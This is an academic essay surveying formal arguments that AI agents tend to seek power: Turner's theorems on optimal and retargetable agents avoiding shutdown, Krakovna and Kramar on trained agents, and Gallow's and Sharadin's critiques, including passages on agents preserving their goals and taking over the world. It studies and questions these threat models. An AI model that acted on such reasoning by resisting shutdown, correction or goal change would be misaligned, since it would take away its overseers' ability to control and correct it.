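Few environments contain such exact copies, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply because it concerns agents that care only about their long-run average reward, which corresponds to a γ of 1. The rewards such an agent receives on the way to wherever it settles don't affect that average, so the routes don't have to match.

The agent cares only about the share of its time it ends up spending in each state. In the building, it could spend all its time in L1, R1, R2 or shutdown, or split its time equally between L1 and L2. It could also split its time between R1 and R2, but that is never better than staying in whichever of the two is better.

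Theorem 6.13 applies to two sets of these long-run patterns when the larger contains a copy of the smaller and no other pattern that could be uniquely best shares a state with either set. Under these conditions, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions have a best pattern only in the larger set as have one only in the smaller. The proof uses the same kind of swap.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If there is another such state, optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than the first. The building has four such states. If their rewards all differ, shutdown has the highest reward of the four in exactly a quarter of the orbit, so at most a quarter of the members make shutdown the best place to end up.

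The agent may still pass through the state. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to idle there forever, but it may well cross the room. An agent can't leave shutdown, however, so it must avoid shutdown entirely if it is to end up anywhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They suggest that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

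"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" gives an example from Pac-Man in which a ghost is about to catch the player from the left. Going left ends the game at once, and the screen then shows the same final position forever. Going right keeps thousands of other long-run patterns possible. If we keep the rules of the game but replace the scoring with other reward functions, going right is optimal for most of them, including many that have nothing to do with eating dots.

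Theorem 6.13 guarantees only that at least as many reward functions favor the larger set as favor the smaller one, but the majority is probably large. Suppose a game could end in any of 1,000 positions, and the agent could choose freely among them and cared only about the final position. Ignoring ties, it would choose any particular position under only one in 1,000 reward functions. Turner and colleagues thought it likely that the tendency is stronger in more complex environments, but left the question for later work.

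"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also doesn't extend all its results from agents that don't discount to agents that discount very slightly. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks POWER when γ is 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper doesn't prove the corresponding result about which actions are optimal.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can see the complete state of its world. Most real tasks are more like poker, where players can't see each other's hands, than chess, where they can see the whole board. The theorem also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, but learned policies are rarely optimal outside simple environments. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold more widely but didn't prove it in this paper.

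The environment must also contain the required copies, and whether it does depends partly on how we describe its states. One critic, in online exchanges with Turner, pointed out that a state could include a record of all the agent's past actions. Shutdown would then be many states instead of one, because a robot that shut down after turning left would be in a different state from one that shut down after turning right. If the record keeps growing after shutdown, we can even describe the environment so that every state has the same number of branches and the same POWER. The tendency to avoid shutdown then disappears, unless we restrict the reward functions. The theorems therefore assume that a reward function can't distinguish between histories that lead to the same state. This is reasonable for an agent that cares only about outcomes, but less so for one that cares how it achieves them.

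Finally, the theorems give every reward function in an orbit equal weight. Turner and colleagues note that some may be much more likely than others to be an agent's actual reward function, since designers try to specify good ones. The proofs could therefore be correct even if counting goals in this way doesn't predict behaviour.

Given these assumptions, Turner and colleagues cautioned that they had not proved that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. They also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others. Turner (2022) went much further in the introduction to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, which includes the theorems. He predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorems.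 They would support the prediction only if the agent could take over the world and doing so led to a set of outcomes that contains a copy of what the agent could achieve otherwise.

Turner later became much more sceptical of the work's practical value. In a 2023 note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an online post that explains the theory, Turner called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its behaviour. We may learn little about a trained system from the optimal policy for its reward function.

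### Cycles, reversible actions and chance

The same forum critic argued that the theorems apply to far fewer environments than a reader of the paper would suppose. The critic raised three main objections, which the paper's conditions support to different degrees.

The objection about cycles is that the theorems may fail when an agent can move around a loop of states. Both sides of the building have a loop, which is not a problem in itself, but the theorems can fail when only one side has a loop of a given length. Suppose the left side had a loop of three rooms in which the agent couldn't stop. If the right side had no such loop, it wouldn't contain a copy of the left, even if it had a hundred rooms where the agent could stay. The result about shutdown would still hold, because it requires only one other state in which the agent can stay.

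The critic also argued that the theorems don't apply in any state where the agent can take an action and then undo it. That claim is too broad, but reversible actions do often violate the conditions of Proposition 6.9. An employee might be able to take a year's leave, resign or apply for promotion. She could get promoted after her leave, but she could also get promoted without taking leave or resigning. The proposition therefore doesn't show that taking leave tends to be optimal more often than resigning.

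A patient agent gains or loses little POWER from a choice that it can quickly undo. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

The objection about chance is the most damaging. The definitions allow for random events, and the theorems hold when the randomness is the same in each copy, for example if every door on both sides of the building jams one time in ten. But if a Pac-Man ghost moves at random, a player who survives can't be certain of reaching any particular final position, because the ghosts' positions are part of the state. A player who walks into a ghost now may still be certain of the result. Every option after surviving then leads to a spread of possible outcomes, so none is a copy of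 the option with a certain result. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness can make the required similarity hard to satisfy.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an environment that violates them may still favour survival. But randomness can also weaken the tendency itself, because having many options helps an agent only if it can control which of them it gets. Suppose again that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that survival offers only a choice between lotteries, each spread evenly over hundreds of final positions. Every lottery is then worth about 1/2. Immediate death leads to a single position, whose reward is above 1/2 about half the time, so nearly half of all reward functions would favour death.

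### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition, even though POWER is defined in terms of optimal values. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent can go north or north-east. North leads to a state from which it can settle in any of three places. North-east leads to a state from which it can reach only two of the three, but it reaches them sooner.

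With random rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 1, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three random numbers. Going north-east leads to a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Each of the three places is equally likely to be the best, and for two of them going north would be a detour, because the agent can get there sooner by going north-east. The delay matters even at a γ of 1, because Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies there as those that remain optimal as γ approaches 1.

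The forum critic proposed a similar example, a car on a one-way street. In a version with five parking spaces in a row, the driver can stay or move forward but can never go back, and the last space is shutdown. With a γ of 1, the driver has a POWER of 5/6 in the first space but only 4/5 after moving to the second. For four-fifths of reward functions, the best space is further down the street, so the driver does better by moving on. The driver still ends up in the last space for only a fifth of reward functions, as Corollary 6.14 leads us to expect. In most cases where the driver moves on, they avoid shutdown but give up POWER to reach the best space.

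When an agent faces a fork between two separate sets of long-run patterns, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends to be both POWER-seeking and optimal. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible. In the counterexample, however, the two sets overlap, so going north isn't the only way to reach the patterns it leads to. The options in many human choices overlap too. Someone who already knows she wants to be a nurse may have no reason to take a general degree first, even though it would leave more careers open to her.

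### The place of mechanism in the proof

The swapping argument uses only states, actions, the probabilities that link them, and rewards, so it does not depend on the mechanism by which an agent chooses. If two agents face the same decision process with the same reward function and discount rate, the same policies are optimal for both, even if one has a brain and the other a trained network. The theorems therefore support premise (3), that option structure can favour power-seeking across different realizers, but only for forks and similar choices, and only if a reward function can fairly represent what the agent wants.

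A mechanism can still matter by determining what an agent can do. A crow and a wheeled robot in the same field face different decision processes because the crow can fly over the fence. But once we have specified the actions and their effects, the proof does not depend on whether the agent has wings or wheels.

The assumption of optimality is harder to separate from mechanism. Turner and colleagues remark that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but that it would be odd to conclude you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment in which an agent chooses between two junctions, each with an astronomically large number of actions. At the left junction, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. At the right junction, one action leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The right junction has more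 POWER because an optimal agent can choose among three outcomes there and only two at the left.

An agent that has to learn by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare ones, so it can choose between two outcomes at the left junction but has no choice at the right. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER that depends on the best policy the agent knows about. How quickly an agent finds good policies depends on how it learns and plans, so two agents that learn or plan differently could gain more usable power by going in opposite directions at the same junctions.

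## Extending the theorem to imperfect and trained agents

The 2021 theorems describe agents that follow optimal policies, which people, animals and trained networks rarely do. If these agents seek power for a shared reason, that reason can't be optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision or training process is retargetable if changing its goal parameter redirects it to different outcomes.

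### The definition and the counting argument

Suppose a traveller comes to a fork and can't turn back once she has chosen. The left road leads only to Ashby. The right road leads to Barton, Corby and Derby, and she can choose among the three later. Her goal parameter is a list of four utilities, one for each town. The 24 ways to assign the utilities 10, 6, 3 and 0 to the towns make up one orbit.

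A traveller who always heads for the best town goes left only if Ashby has the utility of 10, which happens in six of the 24 assignments. In each of those six, swapping Ashby's utility with Barton's, Corby's or Derby's sends her right instead. Applying these three swaps to the six assignments produces 18 different assignments under which she goes right.

The formal definition generalises this. Let θ be the goal parameter, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the process leads to an outcome in set A. A setting of θ favours A over B if f(A | θ) is greater than f(B | θ). The process is retargetable from A to B in n ways if, for each orbit, there are n permutations of the parameter that meet three conditions:

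1. Each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The new settings are all ones that the parameter is allowed to take.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting points.

Turner and Tadepalli proved that when the three conditions hold, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. If k settings in an orbit favour A, each of the n permutations turns them into k different settings that favour B. The third condition ensures that no two permutations produce the same setting, so at least n × k settings favour B. The proof doesn't require maximising, a finite environment or an agent that sees the complete state of the world. Anyone using the theorem must still show that a particular process meets the three conditions.

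"Most" still works like a majority vote here, so comparisons between options can form a cycle. A commenter on the paper constructed a case with three options and three parameter settings in which the first option beats the second under two settings, the second beats the third under two, and the third beats the first under two. The theorem can therefore compare pairs of options, but it doesn't always rank all of them.

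### Which decision rules qualify

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. In Turner and Tadepalli's version, it picks at random among the options whose utility reaches a threshold. If the traveller's threshold is 5, the towns with utilities of 10 and 6 qualify. The traveller is equally likely to go left or right if Ashby is one of those towns, and certain to go right if it isn't.

Another traveller might always go left, whatever the utilities are. Permuting the utilities doesn't change what he does, so his rule isn't retargetable. A fourth traveller ignores the utilities too, but picks one of the four towns at random. The table shows how many of the 24 assignments make each direction more likely.

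| Rule | Right more likely | Equally likely | Left more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 5 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Picks a town at random | 24 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the 24 assignments, the satisficer and the maximiser both go right three-quarters of the time, although the satisficer may look more strongly drawn to the right. Both choose by utility, regardless of which town has it, so each town gets an equal share of the choices over the orbit, and three of the four towns are on the right.

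Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version of this. It covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if the larger set contains n copies of the smaller and the swaps don't change which options are available overall. So the requirement of exact copies, which limited the 2021 theorems, remains. The rules covered include:

- choosing the worst option instead of the best;
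- choosing each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so that better options are more likely but mistakes happen (Boltzmann rationality);
- drawing a few options at random and taking the best of them;
- picking at random from, say, the top tenth of the options (quantilising).

Several of these rules resemble human decisions more closely than maximising does, since people often consider only a few options, make mistakes or settle for something adequate. But the rules assume that the agent can reach whatever it picks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination, which still requires finding the way there. The theorem can therefore apply to an agent that is far from optimal, but not to an incompetent one.

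The definition is also broader than the word "retargetable" suggests. It restricts only settings that favour A, so a process with no such settings meets the definition automatically. The traveller who picks a town at random meets it for this reason, and so would a ball that always rolls right. If retargetability is to help explain why brains and trained networks behave alike, we need the ordinary sense, in which changing the goal changes the result.

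Whether an agent tends to keep its options open also depends on what the goal parameter assigns utilities to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and dies unless it climbs down a ladder. If the parameter assigns utilities to the moves themselves, a maximiser makes a fatal move in four-fifths of the settings in which all five utilities differ. If it assigns utilities to later outcomes, the maximiser climbs down in most settings, because most of those outcomes require the player to be alive. Both processes are retargetable, but only the second tends to keep options open. Premise (3) therefore requires agents that choose actions for their consequences, which excludes an animal that has merely come to like certain movements.

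### A stronger result about shutdown

Turner and Tadepalli also strengthened the 2021 result about optimal agents. If the larger set of outcomes contains n copies of the smaller, at least n times as many reward functions in each orbit favour the larger set. In the eight-state building, an agent can stay forever in shutdown or in any of three other states. The reward for shutdown can be swapped with the reward for any of those three, so n is 3. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward under at least three-quarters of the reward functions in every orbit, including ties where shutting down is just as good.

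So the guarantee gets stronger as the number of options grows, which the 2021 paper had left open. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that as few as one in a million reward functions may make immediate death optimal in Pac-Man. But both claims are about optimal agents, so they don't show how often a trained agent would avoid shutdown.

### Retargetable training

The same definition applies to training if the goal parameter is the reward function and the result is the trained agent's behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli proved this for a simple learner that chooses among five buttons, each with a fixed reward. The learner usually presses the button with the best results so far but sometimes tries another, and after 100 trials it settles on the one it rates highest. If it explores on one trial in five, the chance that it never tries the best button is at most 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%. Swapping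 the first button's reward with another's almost always redirects the trained agent, so the training process is retargetable from the first button to the other four in four ways.

Larger systems are harder to analyse. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning method, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge because it never reached the key in the first room. If its designers rewarded it only for collecting items, changing the value of each item would not affect what it learned, because it would never collect one. Its training therefore isn't retargetable out of the first room. A better explorer might learn to stay in the first room for the key when the key is worth more, and to leave for a sword when the designers swap the two rewards. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later method that explores much more of the game, to be more retargetable still.

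Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, partly because a useful method can teach many different tasks. On this view, early systems failed to resist shutdown because they couldn't learn such complicated behaviour. This is plausible but unproven, and a better method might also be better at teaching a system to accept shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results needn't be worrying if the AI's goals match human interests.

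### Goals compatible with training

Designers don't pick reward functions at random, so counting all possible ones may reveal little about the agents they train. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, narrowed the count to goals that fit an agent's training. A goal here is again a reward function, but not necessarily the one the designers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour is optimal in the states it visited during training.

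One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that ran there could have learned either to get the coin or to reach the end. When researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the trained agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. Suppose it can go to any of three new rooms on the next step and stay there, and that γ is 0.9. A reward collected on every step from then on adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its value on a single step. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, so shutting down is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times that of any of the rooms.

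Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one room produces a new goal. Under this goal, the agent avoids shutdown because it can collect the large reward ten times by staying in that room. Krakovna and Kramar treat the new goal as equally compatible with the agent's behaviour in training, because the agent visited neither state then. Each of the three rooms gives a different swap, so for every compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least three favour avoiding it. With n such rooms, the fraction of compatible goals that favour avoiding shutdown is at least n/(n + 1), ignoring ties. If the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these goals, the probability that it avoids shutdown is also at least n/(n + 1).

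The proof depends on six simplifying assumptions, all of which Krakovna and Kramar list:

1. *The agent learns a goal.* They represent the goal by a reward function, and assume that the agent pursues it optimally in the new situation. Optimality therefore comes back in, though for a learned goal instead of the designers' goal.
2. *Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set.* Rewards can take infinitely many values, so "equally likely" has no clear meaning for the whole set until someone specifies a distribution. The proof really needs only that goals which differ by one of these swaps are equally likely.
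3. *The environment has finitely many states and actions.*
4. *Rewards are never negative.* Suppose shutdown has a reward of −1 and a room has a reward of −2. Shutting down costs 1 and staying in the room costs 20. After the swap, shutting down costs 2 and staying costs 10, so the agent still shuts down.
5. *The agent is patient.* If γ were 0.5 and a room took three steps to reach, the agent's visits to it would count only half as much as one visit to shutdown, and the swap might not work. As γ approaches 1, every state that the agent can reach and keep returning to eventually qualifies.
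6. *The new situation is cut off from training.* The agent can't get from it to any state that it visited before. The proof also takes for granted that a swap leaves the training behaviour optimal. If some action that the agent passed up in training would have led to the new rooms, a large reward there might have made that action better.

The assumption about how training picks a goal seems to me the hardest to accept. A critic described a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the mouse tended to head for that corner and look for cheese once it was close. Very few of the goals compatible with its training would have led to this behavior, since most put rewards in arbitrary places in the new mazes. One could reply that the proof is meant to predict only that the mouse avoids being switched off, not where it goes,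 and that a mouse that wants cheese must also stay switched on. That may be right, but the prediction then depends on what the mouse learned to want, not on a count of compatible goals.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that Krakovna and Kramar replace one idealisation, that the agent is optimal, with another, that its goal fits its training. Tarsney argues that results give only limited support to instrumental convergence if they need substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment.

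Even if a trained agent did avoid shutdown, option structure might not be the reason. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose designers want it to shut down. If the agent treats the steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves, rather than only as useful for reaching it, it may have a reason to stay on and keep taking them.

### The process and the agent it produces

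Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the policy it produces. A key-cutting machine is retargetable in this sense because it can make keys for thousands of locks, though each key fits only one. Even if most reward functions would lead a training process to produce agents that avoid shutdown, one of its agents may have a goal that favors shutdown.

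Evolution, learning and AI training all look retargetable in the ordinary sense. Breeders produced greyhounds by selecting for speed and sheepdogs by selecting for herding. A rat that has learned to press the left lever for food will learn to press the right one if an experimenter moves the food. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities, much as a different reward function might give a trained network different goals. These examples don't show that the processes meet the formal conditions, which require particular swaps to reverse particular choices.

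Some agents are also retargetable themselves. A taxi driver goes wherever the passenger asks, and a language agent plans for whatever objective its user states. A rat can acquire new goals throughout its life because it keeps learning. A network that no longer learns and takes no instructions can't be redirected in either way, even if different training could have given it a different goal. Evidence about people therefore bears more directly on AI systems that take on new goals in use than on systems with one fixed goal.

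For an agent with a fixed goal, Clark offers an argument that doesn't count alternatives. The agent treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in human correction. If it must keep running to achieve the goal, the chance that humans will stop it lowers the goal's expected value, so it has a reason to reduce that chance, other things being equal. This argument applies to a particular agent, but it needs stronger assumptions about what the agent prefers and believes. It also shows only that the agent has an incentive, since every available way of acting on it might have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit.

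Retargetability is still the best candidate for a property that brains, evolution and training share, but it isn't quite the cause that premise (3) requires. A traveller who wants to see Corby takes the right-hand road because it leads there, not because she would also have taken it to see Barton. Thorstad makes a related objection to the whole method of counting permuted goals. Retargetability explains why most travellers in a group will take the right-hand road if their favourite towns vary enough, even if some are careless or easily satisfied. It supports premise (3) as a claim about populations of agents with varied goals, provided that they can reach the outcomes they choose and that the larger set contains copies of the smaller.

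## Gallow's argument that random desires seldom converge on power

In their theorems, Turner and colleagues count goals that assign value to states, so an agent values a state equally whichever route it takes there. Gallow also studies agents with varied goals, but lets them care about the route. Most of the means on Bostrom's list then lose their advantage, although a tendency to keep choices open remains.

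### Desires drawn at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires nobody designed. She might want to know the digits of pi, or to be dead. A function D represents her desires by giving each "world", or complete way that history could go, a number that is higher the better that world satisfies her. Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each world.

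We don't know what D is, so Gallow draws it at random under three conditions:

- *Equal means.* We expect every world to satisfy Sia to the same degree, which Gallow calls μ (mu).
- *Symmetry.* A world is as likely to score a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- *Independence.* Learning how much Sia wants some worlds tells us nothing about how much she wants the others.

These conditions fit Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is puts hardly any limit on what its final goals could be.

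In a small-world decision, at least one world could come about through either of two acts. In a grand-world decision, each world includes the act that Sia chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. Suppose Sia can choose tea, choose coffee, or toss a coin between them. If her worlds include only the drink, tossing the coin can't be the single best choice, because its expected utility is the average of the other two. If they also include how she got the drink, she may prefer the coin to both because she enjoys the suspense. In a grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make any given act uniquely best. For example, Sia could assign a utility of 1 to every world in which she performs that act and 0 to the rest.

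Gallow thinks real choices are grand-world decisions, since what an agent does is part of what happens. If Sia is calculating pi and could take a break to put humanity's atoms to other uses, we shouldn't rule out that she would rather keep calculating.

### Even odds and a bias against chance

If two acts have different expected consequences, Sia's desires are as likely to favour the first as the second, and this is true of small-world decisions too. This is because any set of desires that favours act A over act B has a mirror image around μ, in which a world 3 points above μ is instead 3 points below. The mirror-image desires are just as likely, and they favour B by the same margin. So if Sia can only acquire a fortune or give one away, each act is best for half of her possible desires.

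With three or more acts, Sia may be more likely to choose some than others. Gallow now assumes that her desire for each world follows the same bell curve. In a grand-world decision, acts that leave less to chance are then more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. An act that is certain to lead to one world has the value Sia gives that world, which may be very high or very low. If an act could lead to any of 100 worlds, its value is the average of 100 unrelated numbers, which is probably close to μ.

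To measure how little an act leaves to chance, Gallow squares the probability of each world it could lead to, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The result is 1 if the outcome is certain, about 0.71 if two worlds are equally likely, and 0.1 if 100 are. The effect on Sia's choice can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has a 38% probability of choosing the one that leaves least to chance, compared with 33% and 29% for the others. Gallow points out that a person picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

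In a grand-world decision with n acts, Sia also chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. Each act has an even chance of beating each rival, and an act that beats one rival is more likely to be one she values highly, and so more likely to beat the next. If one of three acts would gain her power, she therefore has at most a 50% probability of choosing it, since each of the other two has at least 25%.

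Gallow doubts that a bias against chance would favour the means on Bostrom's list. If Sia improves her own mind, she can't be sure what she will choose afterwards, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Staying alive may also leave more to chance if she is a disruptive agent. In the comments on an online draft of Gallow's paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, one reader suggested that Sia would eliminate other agents to make the world more predictable. Gallow replied that people's response to the attempt might be hard to predict.

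### Take or wait

Many decisions come in stages, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make them. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want to do at each later stage and chooses her present step accordingly.

Suppose there are five prizes, *a* to *e*, and that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. On the fifth day, she has to take *e*. She has five plans, one for each prize, and the outcome of each is certain. If Sia is resolute, each plan has a 20% probability of being the best. Only one plan starts with taking a prize, so she has an 80% probability of waiting on the first day.

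If she is sophisticated, she compares *a* with the best of the other four, since she expects to take it when its day comes. She prefers *a* to all four only 20% of the time, so she also waits 80% of the time, like the driver in the first of five parking spaces. Sia tends to favour choices that allow more choices later, whether she is resolute or sophisticated. This part of Gallow's argument comes closest to Turner and colleagues, and it shows why even odds between any two plans don't imply even odds for the first step.

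### Russian roulette

A tendency towards more choices doesn't necessarily favour survival. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can end the game alive or play a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again.

Suppose Sia can play at most four rounds, so she has five plans: stop after zero, one, two, three or four rounds. If the plans were equally likely to be best, a resolute Sia would play the first round 80% of the time, even though playing all four rounds gives her a 52% chance of dying. Plans with more rounds leave more to chance, so the figure falls to roughly three-quarters if her desires follow the bell curve. Gallow says a sophisticated Sia would also be much more likely to play than not, but less likely than a resolute one.

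This result depends on the grand-world assumption. Sia usually plays because, in the model, being alive after two rounds is a different outcome from being alive after none, and her desires for the two are unrelated. If she cared only about whether she ended up alive, she would take the safe option whenever she preferred life, which would be half the time. The example does show that having more choices can conflict with staying alive, but the game ends as soon as she is safe, whereas survival outside such games usually brings further choices.

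Gallow adds that a future without humans might give Sia fewer choices, because agents tend to force decisions on one another. So we can't infer from her tendency to favour having more choices later whether she would want humans gone.

### Keeping one's desires

Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, keeping her desires is never worse. Keeping them is better if she prefers *b* and makes no difference if she prefers *a*.

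In the grand-world version, she also cares about whether her desires change. She compares one world, in which they change and she gets *a*, with the better of two worlds in which they don't. If her desires for all three worlds follow the same distribution, she keeps her present desires two-thirds of the time. The advantage again comes from having more options. Gallow expects it in a great many decisions, though not all, since an agent may sometimes get what it wants by changing its desires.

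*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it has. The objection seems less effective against Gallow's example, because Sia decides while she still has her old desires, and she would be choosing an act that she expects to satisfy those desires less.

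### Outcomes that share features

Independence is the hardest of Gallow's assumptions to accept. Someone who loves a world with a billion paperclips will probably also like one with a billion and one. Several readers of the draft made this objection, and one suggested a distribution in which similar worlds tend to get similar values.

The result about two acts still holds after this change if Sia's desires follow correlated bell curves with the same mean, because they can still be reflected around μ. The result about several acts can fail. In the grand-world version of the tea and coffee example, with independent bell curves, tossing the coin is best about 30% of the time. But if Sia values a cup of tea almost equally whether she chose it or won it, the coin is hardly ever best, and the 25% minimum no longer holds.

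Correlation can also restore a tendency towards power. One commenter imagined an agent that can either make small changes to the world or first improve its technology and then make larger ones. The commenter argued that for most desires the best plan would start with the improvement, even though any particular plan with it may have only even odds of being better than any particular plan without it. Gallow replied that plans with more later choices are more numerous but may leave more to chance, and did not know which effect would be stronger. The commenter then proposed a version without chance, in which both first steps lead to the same number of later actions.

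An example with a dial shows why independence matters. Sia can set the dial to −1, 0 or 1 without better technology, and to −10, 0 or 10 with it. If her desires for the settings are independent, neither situation has an advantage, because each offers three options. But suppose −1, 0 and 1 are so similar that she doesn't care which she gets, while −10, 0 and 10 are quite different. Better technology is then never worse, since she can still choose 0, and it is strictly better two-thirds of the time. It has this advantage because it gives her a wider range of outcomes, even though the number of options is the same.

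### Whether grand worlds rule out convergence

A means is useful to agents with different goals if it helps each of them reach an end they could also have pursued another way. If a train gets to Corby nine times in ten and a bus only half the time, someone who wants to be in Corby has a reason to take the train. Gallow's grand-world model, however, treats "Corby by train" and "Corby by bus" as different outcomes, and Sia's desires for the two are unrelated. Almost no one in the model simply wants to be in Corby, so to that extent the model does remove convergence by construction.

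The problem is the combination of grand worlds and independence. Gallow is right that agents can care about what they do, but a model could allow for this and still make the two arrivals almost equally attractive. Even with this combination, some convergence remains, since Sia still tends to wait for more prizes and to keep her desires.

Tarsney, who does not assume independence, accepts that an agent might be so averse to seeking power that it would refuse to do so even when power served its other goals. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to be attracted to seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney therefore thinks such an agent might still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, though this tendency would weaken the more the agent cared about its acts relative to their results.

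Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false", because for most items on Bostrom's list there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely than not to pursue them. That seems too strong, since Bostrom claimed only that these means would help in a wide range of situations, which allows for exceptions. But Gallow does establish that we can't infer convergence from ignorance of an agent's desires without saying something about the decision it faces.

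In a reply to critics of their work on AI risk, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional convergence arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals. They suggest assuming more about its environment instead. If people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems and frustrated most of their goals, a desire for power or self-preservation would be more likely to end in catastrophe. This is a reasonable way to strengthen the argument, but it makes the conclusion depend on how people treat the systems.

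### What it takes to promote a goal

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an act to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the act makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Doing nothing doesn't always work as the baseline. If any follow-up would ruin a job application, doing nothing promotes getting the job, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

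Comparing an act with whatever the agent would otherwise have done doesn't work either. Suppose an applicant is certain to get a job if she writes to either the head of department or the dean, and she would write to the dean if she didn't write to the head. By this comparison, writing to the head doesn't raise her probability of getting the job, even though it guarantees that she gets it.

Sharadin proposes that an act promotes a goal only compared with a specified alternative. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, cooking and eating people will promote it better than cooking and eating poison. This is alarming only if Brett is likely to face that choice.

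The same applies to resources. For almost any goal, trying to acquire extreme amounts is better than trying to acquire none. But that preference is dangerous only if those are the only options, and people could prevent that by making moderate amounts easy to get. A general preference for extreme over moderate amounts would be more worrying, but many goals give no reason for one. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

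Some goals, such as calculating more and more digits of pi, have no natural limit. Sharadin replies that extreme resources may be useful for such a goal without being worth pursuing, much as Gallow says about becoming a billionaire. Sharadin also points out that Bostrom gives no reason to think most goals are like this.

On another account of promotion, an act promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. Counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but having an extra dollar doesn't make the world any more like one in which you have bought gum. Sharadin concludes that this account doesn't support convergence on extreme resources either. But the account also rules out ordinary means, such as putting a dollar in your pocket before you go to the shop, unless we count being better prepared as a kind of fit.

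Sharadin argues against the claim that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources. An argument from organisms to AI doesn't need that claim. He finds it very plausible that nearly any agent does better by acquiring some resources than by acquiring none.

### Projecting within a class of decisions

Gallow assigns probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she might face, because there seems to be no natural way to assign them across all possible decisions. We therefore can't infer from the results how often an agent will have a reason to seek power. We also can't assume that power-seeking has the same causal profile wherever it occurs. Anyone projecting from organisms to AI has to claim a shared profile for a particular class of situations, such as choices between two options with similar drawbacks and risks, where one preserves several valuable outcomes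 and the other rules them out.

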